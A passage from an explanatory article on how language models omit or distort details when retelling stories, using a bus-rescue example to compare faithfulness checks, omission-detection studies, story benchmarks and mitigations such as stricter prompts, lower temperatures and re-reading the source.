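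Without the mirrored seed, shortening could explain all 24 lost hesitations. The model dropped "at once" from 10 of 100 retellings of that seed. If it had no preference, it should have dropped the hesitation about as often, so shortening may account for 10 of the 21 points. The other 11 suggest a preference for a driver who acts at once. Eight are extra omissions of the hesitation, and three are the margin by which changes from "hesitated" to "acted at once" outnumber the reverse.

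The 21-point figure is the better measure of how far readers are misled, because a reader who learns only that the driver threw a rope will probably assume there was no hesitation, whatever the reason for the omission. The 11-point figure is better evidence about the model. Both figures apply only to this story, however many times the model retells it.

### Comparing the model with people

A drift of 21 points is peculiar to models only if people drift less when they do the same job. People would need the same seed texts, instructions and length limit, and should have the source in front of them while they write. If they removed the hesitation 30 times and added it 4 times, their net drift would be 26 points, and the model's retellings would be more faithful than theirs.

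Comparisons of people's and models' summaries have had mixed results. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* found that models' summaries of medical articles were significantly more general than the articles, while experts' summaries were not. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) had graduate students summarise 15 short stories that models had also summarised. Three annotators judged whether each claim was faithful, and all three agreed on 76% of the students' claims and 73% of the models', which is not a significant difference. Whether a claim is faithful seems to be about as open to dispute in people's summaries as in models'.

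### What the usual checks measure

Hundreds of retellings show what a model tends to do, but a user often has just one and wants to know whether to trust it. Most automatic checks either count the words the retelling shares with the original story or test its claims against that story.

Overlap scores count the words or word sequences that two texts have in common. If a retelling of "The driver hesitated and then threw a rope" changes "hesitated" to "paused", seven of the eight words still match. The same number match if it changes "hesitated" to "ran", although the driver no longer hesitates before helping.

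Claim-based checks are better at catching such a change. They split the retelling into small claims or single sentences, and a model tests each against the source. A typical prompt, from *Averaging Bias* (2026), gives the model the source and one sentence from a summary, and the sentence counts as faithful only if the source supports every factual claim in it.

Suppose a model retells the bus story like this: "A bus stood on a bridge with a dead engine. The driver saw a teenager in the water and threw a rope, and the teenager survived. The morning engine check had never happened." The source supports every claim, so the retelling gets a perfect score. But it leaves out why the bus stopped, who skipped the check, the hesitation and the passenger. A search for contradictions wouldn't catch these omissions either. In a study by Park and colleagues, at least one judge found an accountability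 distortion in 34% of the more serious news stories that passed such a search.

Checking whether the source's facts appear in the retelling reveals part of the problem. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) scores faithfulness as the share of a summary's facts that the source supports, and coverage as the share of the source's key facts that appear in the summary. Suppose the bus story has eight key facts: the engine failed, the failure stopped the bus, the driver saw the teenager, the driver hesitated, the driver threw a rope, a passenger helped, the teenager survived, and the driver had skipped the check. The retelling above scores 100% for faithfulness and 50% for coverage. The 50% is a useful warning, but a retelling that omitted four less important facts could get the same score.

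*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) extracts and compares relations, meaning who did what to whom. Its method can recover the actor from a passive sentence such as "the check was skipped by the driver", but not an actor whom the retelling never mentions. To catch that omission, a user would have to take each relation in the source and look for it in the retelling.

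### FABLES, StorySumm and their successors

Researchers test the checks on benchmarks, collections of summaries with known errors. Two story benchmarks from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they use old models. According to *VeriTrail* (2025), FABLES contains summaries of 26 recent books, split into claims, each labelled faithful or unfaithful by people who had read the book. StorySumm contains 96 summaries by GPT and Claude models of 32 stories from amateur writing forums.

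*VeriTrail* extended FABLES by regenerating the summaries for 22 of the books in stages, from summaries of short passages up to a summary of the whole book. This lets researchers trace an error to the stage where it entered. The source did not fully support 14% of the claims in the new version. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) also covers book-length texts and sorts errors into unsupported additions, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations, and sentences that are wrong throughout.

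The more recent *LongNovel* (2026) has 600 test items that pair summaries with passages of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from Chinese novels and English books. Models made some of the errors in the summaries naturally and inserted others on the researchers' instructions. On the longest passages, DeepSeek-v4-flash detected bad summaries with a balanced accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.50 for guessing.

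*LongNovel*'s eight error types do not include omission. If a detector flags a summary for leaving out something peripheral, the benchmark counts the flag as a mistake. That is reasonable for a summary of a novel, but a detector could score well on this benchmark and still miss that a retelling has left out a passenger.

### Looking for what is missing

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well models detect omissions in clinical notes, where a missing allergy can harm a patient. They took complete notes of consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Model judges of eight designs then scored each flawed copy and the original note against the transcript. The judges gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had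 been removed. Random guessing would give 50%. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Their explanation is that a model asked "Is anything missing?" has no text to check. Rewording the question, taking votes among several answers and optimising the prompt automatically did not make detection usable. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking whether each one appeared in the note helped, but still missed most of the flawed notes. A version with a separate check for each fact found 24.6% of the flawed notes and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the intact ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt found 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

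For the bus story, the list could be a set of questions that each require a quotation from the retelling:

- Why did the bus stop?
- Did the driver hesitate?
- Who helped with the rope?
- Who skipped the engine check?
- Does the retelling make the skipped check the cause of the breakdown?
- Did the teenager ever make contact?

A person can answer these in a minute or two. With a long source, choosing what belongs on the list is harder. Two models that graded the importance of the same clinical details agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). Agreement was 0.66 when models had written grading rules, but that test used a different pair of models and a different set of details. Anyone making such a list for stories should therefore first write a rule for what to include, such as every detail about who acted, what caused what, how certain each claim is and how things ended.

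Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, adapt the idea of changing a detail in the source so that it works on one finished text. They change a fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and have a model calculate how probable the summary is given each version:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | changed source)

Here ℓ is the average log probability of the summary's tokens. A retelling that mentions the driver's hesitation becomes less probable when the source says that the driver acted at once, so Δ is large. Δ should be close to zero if the retelling never mentions how the driver reacted.

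Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a particular fact and the other omitted it. Given a random summary of each kind, the method identified the one with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best check that only compared the texts did so 64% of the time. But the method's score also changes when someone merely rewords the source. After the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, the method was right only 59% to 62% of the time.

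### Stricter instructions

Preventing these distortions would be better than searching for them afterwards, and the obvious way to try is to ask the model to be accurate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having small Llama and Mistral models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The test used 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the claims in each new version against the original.

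One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus was fined instead. After 50 rounds, the offender had become the victim: a rock hit the bus, and the bus received compensation. After 100, a small car received the compensation, the story included an explosion, and the driver was no longer mentioned.

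The choice of language made a large difference. On the news articles, Llama's factuality score had an average slope of −0.004 per round through French and −0.018 through Thai. For Mistral, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be steady losses, because a fall of 0.038 per round would cover the whole scale in 27 rounds. In the chain with the most languages, the score was 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all the damage came in the first ten.

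Mohamed and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by having Llama translate 30 of the news articles under three instructions: translate the article, translate it keeping all the original meaning, or do the same without adding, omitting or modifying any detail. More of the facts survived under stricter instructions. The paper shows this in graphs without giving numbers, so the size of the benefit is unclear, and the test covered only one small model.

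Larger models still have this problem. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. Even the best models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end.

An instruction works better if it names the distortion. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, with instructions only to keep the meaning and invent nothing, increases in certainty were still 1.4 times as common as decreases in paraphrases. Adding a request to preserve certainty balanced the two. The full prompt cut the share of sentences with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news writing.

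A general request for accuracy can even backfire. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, models told to avoid inaccuracies overgeneralised more than models simply asked for a summary. The odds of overgeneralising roughly doubled, which Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* misreported as the models being twice as likely to overgeneralise. The share of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts with a broad conclusion rose from 65% to 80%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 50% to 56%. Nobody has established why, but it may be because the instruction didn't mention the scope of the conclusions.

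### Lower temperatures

The evidence on temperature conflicts. In the translation chains, higher temperatures caused more distortion. At a temperature close to zero, the factuality score dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. One article reported that the football body UEFA had fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed the national anthems. At the lowest temperature, the text still mentioned the booing after 100 rounds. At 0.75, it described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1, it said the fines followed unspecified "incidents". Likewise, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

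But in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, always choosing the most probable token increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly toward more certainty. The earlier formula for combining training and sampling would allow both results, since a low temperature helps only where the faithful wording is already more probable. Whether this explains the difference is a guess, as the experiments used different models and measures. A user can check which result holds for one model by running the mirrored seeds at two temperatures.

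### Going back to the source

When a text is too long to process at once, a program may summarise it in pieces and then summarise the summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, reintroduced passages from the original at every merging step. They tested six ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 models on 194 books and 151 court cases. With the smaller model, two methods that replaced the intermediate summaries with source passages raised one faithfulness score for the books by about 10 points. Methods that kept the summaries and added the passages as evidence did about as well as ordinary merging on this kind of faithfulness score, but one of them performed best across all the measures.

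Part of the 10-point gain may come from similar wording, since a summary written from original passages will tend to resemble them. The score measures whether the source supports the summary, not whether the summary kept more of the important details.

A user can also correct a finished retelling against the source. Subbiah and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare claims in story summaries with the story and rewrite any that were ambiguous or unsupported. Most annotators judged 20% of the original claims faithful, compared with 89% of the rewritten ones. This method only corrects existing sentences, so it wouldn't restore the bus passenger, whom the retelling omits. A user should therefore combine it with a list of required details.

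### Asking for an untidy ending

If models tend to add gratitude and lessons, a user could ask for an ending that leaves things unresolved. None of the experiments above tested this. The likely weakness is overcorrection, since a model told to avoid neat endings might remove a letter of thanks that the teenager actually sent, which would be as unfaithful as inventing one.

A safer instruction would tie the ending to the source, for example: "End where the report ends, and add no thanks, punishment or lesson that it does not contain." Mirrored seeds can show whether this works. Suppose that without the instruction, a model adds a letter to 30 of 100 retellings and removes a real one from 2. The instruction has worked if these figures change to 5 and 4, but if they change to 1 and 25, the model has mostly switched from adding letters to removing real ones.

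### When a departure has a good reason

All these measurements depend on what counts as a distortion, and researchers disagree about that. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* treats any broadening of the conclusions as a fault if somebody asks only for a summary. Fox and colleagues also count every lost fact, but they concede that a good clinical note can leave some out. Park and colleagues accept changes that follow from the assigned narrator's point of view, except changes to who did what or what caused what.

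Even standard prompts differ on which inferences count as faithful. Suppose a retelling says the bus driver was afraid, which the source at most implies. *Averaging Bias* uses a prompt that rules out unsupported inferences and counts doubtful sentences as unfaithful, while the prompt in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* allows reasonable conclusions from the text. Readers also disagree about causes. Subbiah and colleagues found that when a summary skips part of the reason for an event, some readers see a fair abbreviation and others think it changes what happened.

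The exception that Park and colleagues make for causes seems right for news but too strict for some first-person stories. If the teenager tells the bus story, they may know that the bus was standing on the bridge and that its engine was dead without knowing that one caused the other. A truthful account from the water would leave out the link, but the omission would still count as an unwarranted distortion under the rule. The argument for keeping the rule is that people disagree so much about which omissions a narrator's viewpoint excuses that a more flexible rule would be hard to apply consistently.

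Whether a change misleads also depends on what readers know about the text. The teenager's account can fairly leave out the engine check, but the omission misleads readers if a website republishes the account as a report of the accident. A coder should therefore record every change first, then note separately whether the task justified it. An editor who later uses the retelling for another purpose can then see all the changes, including those the original task justified.
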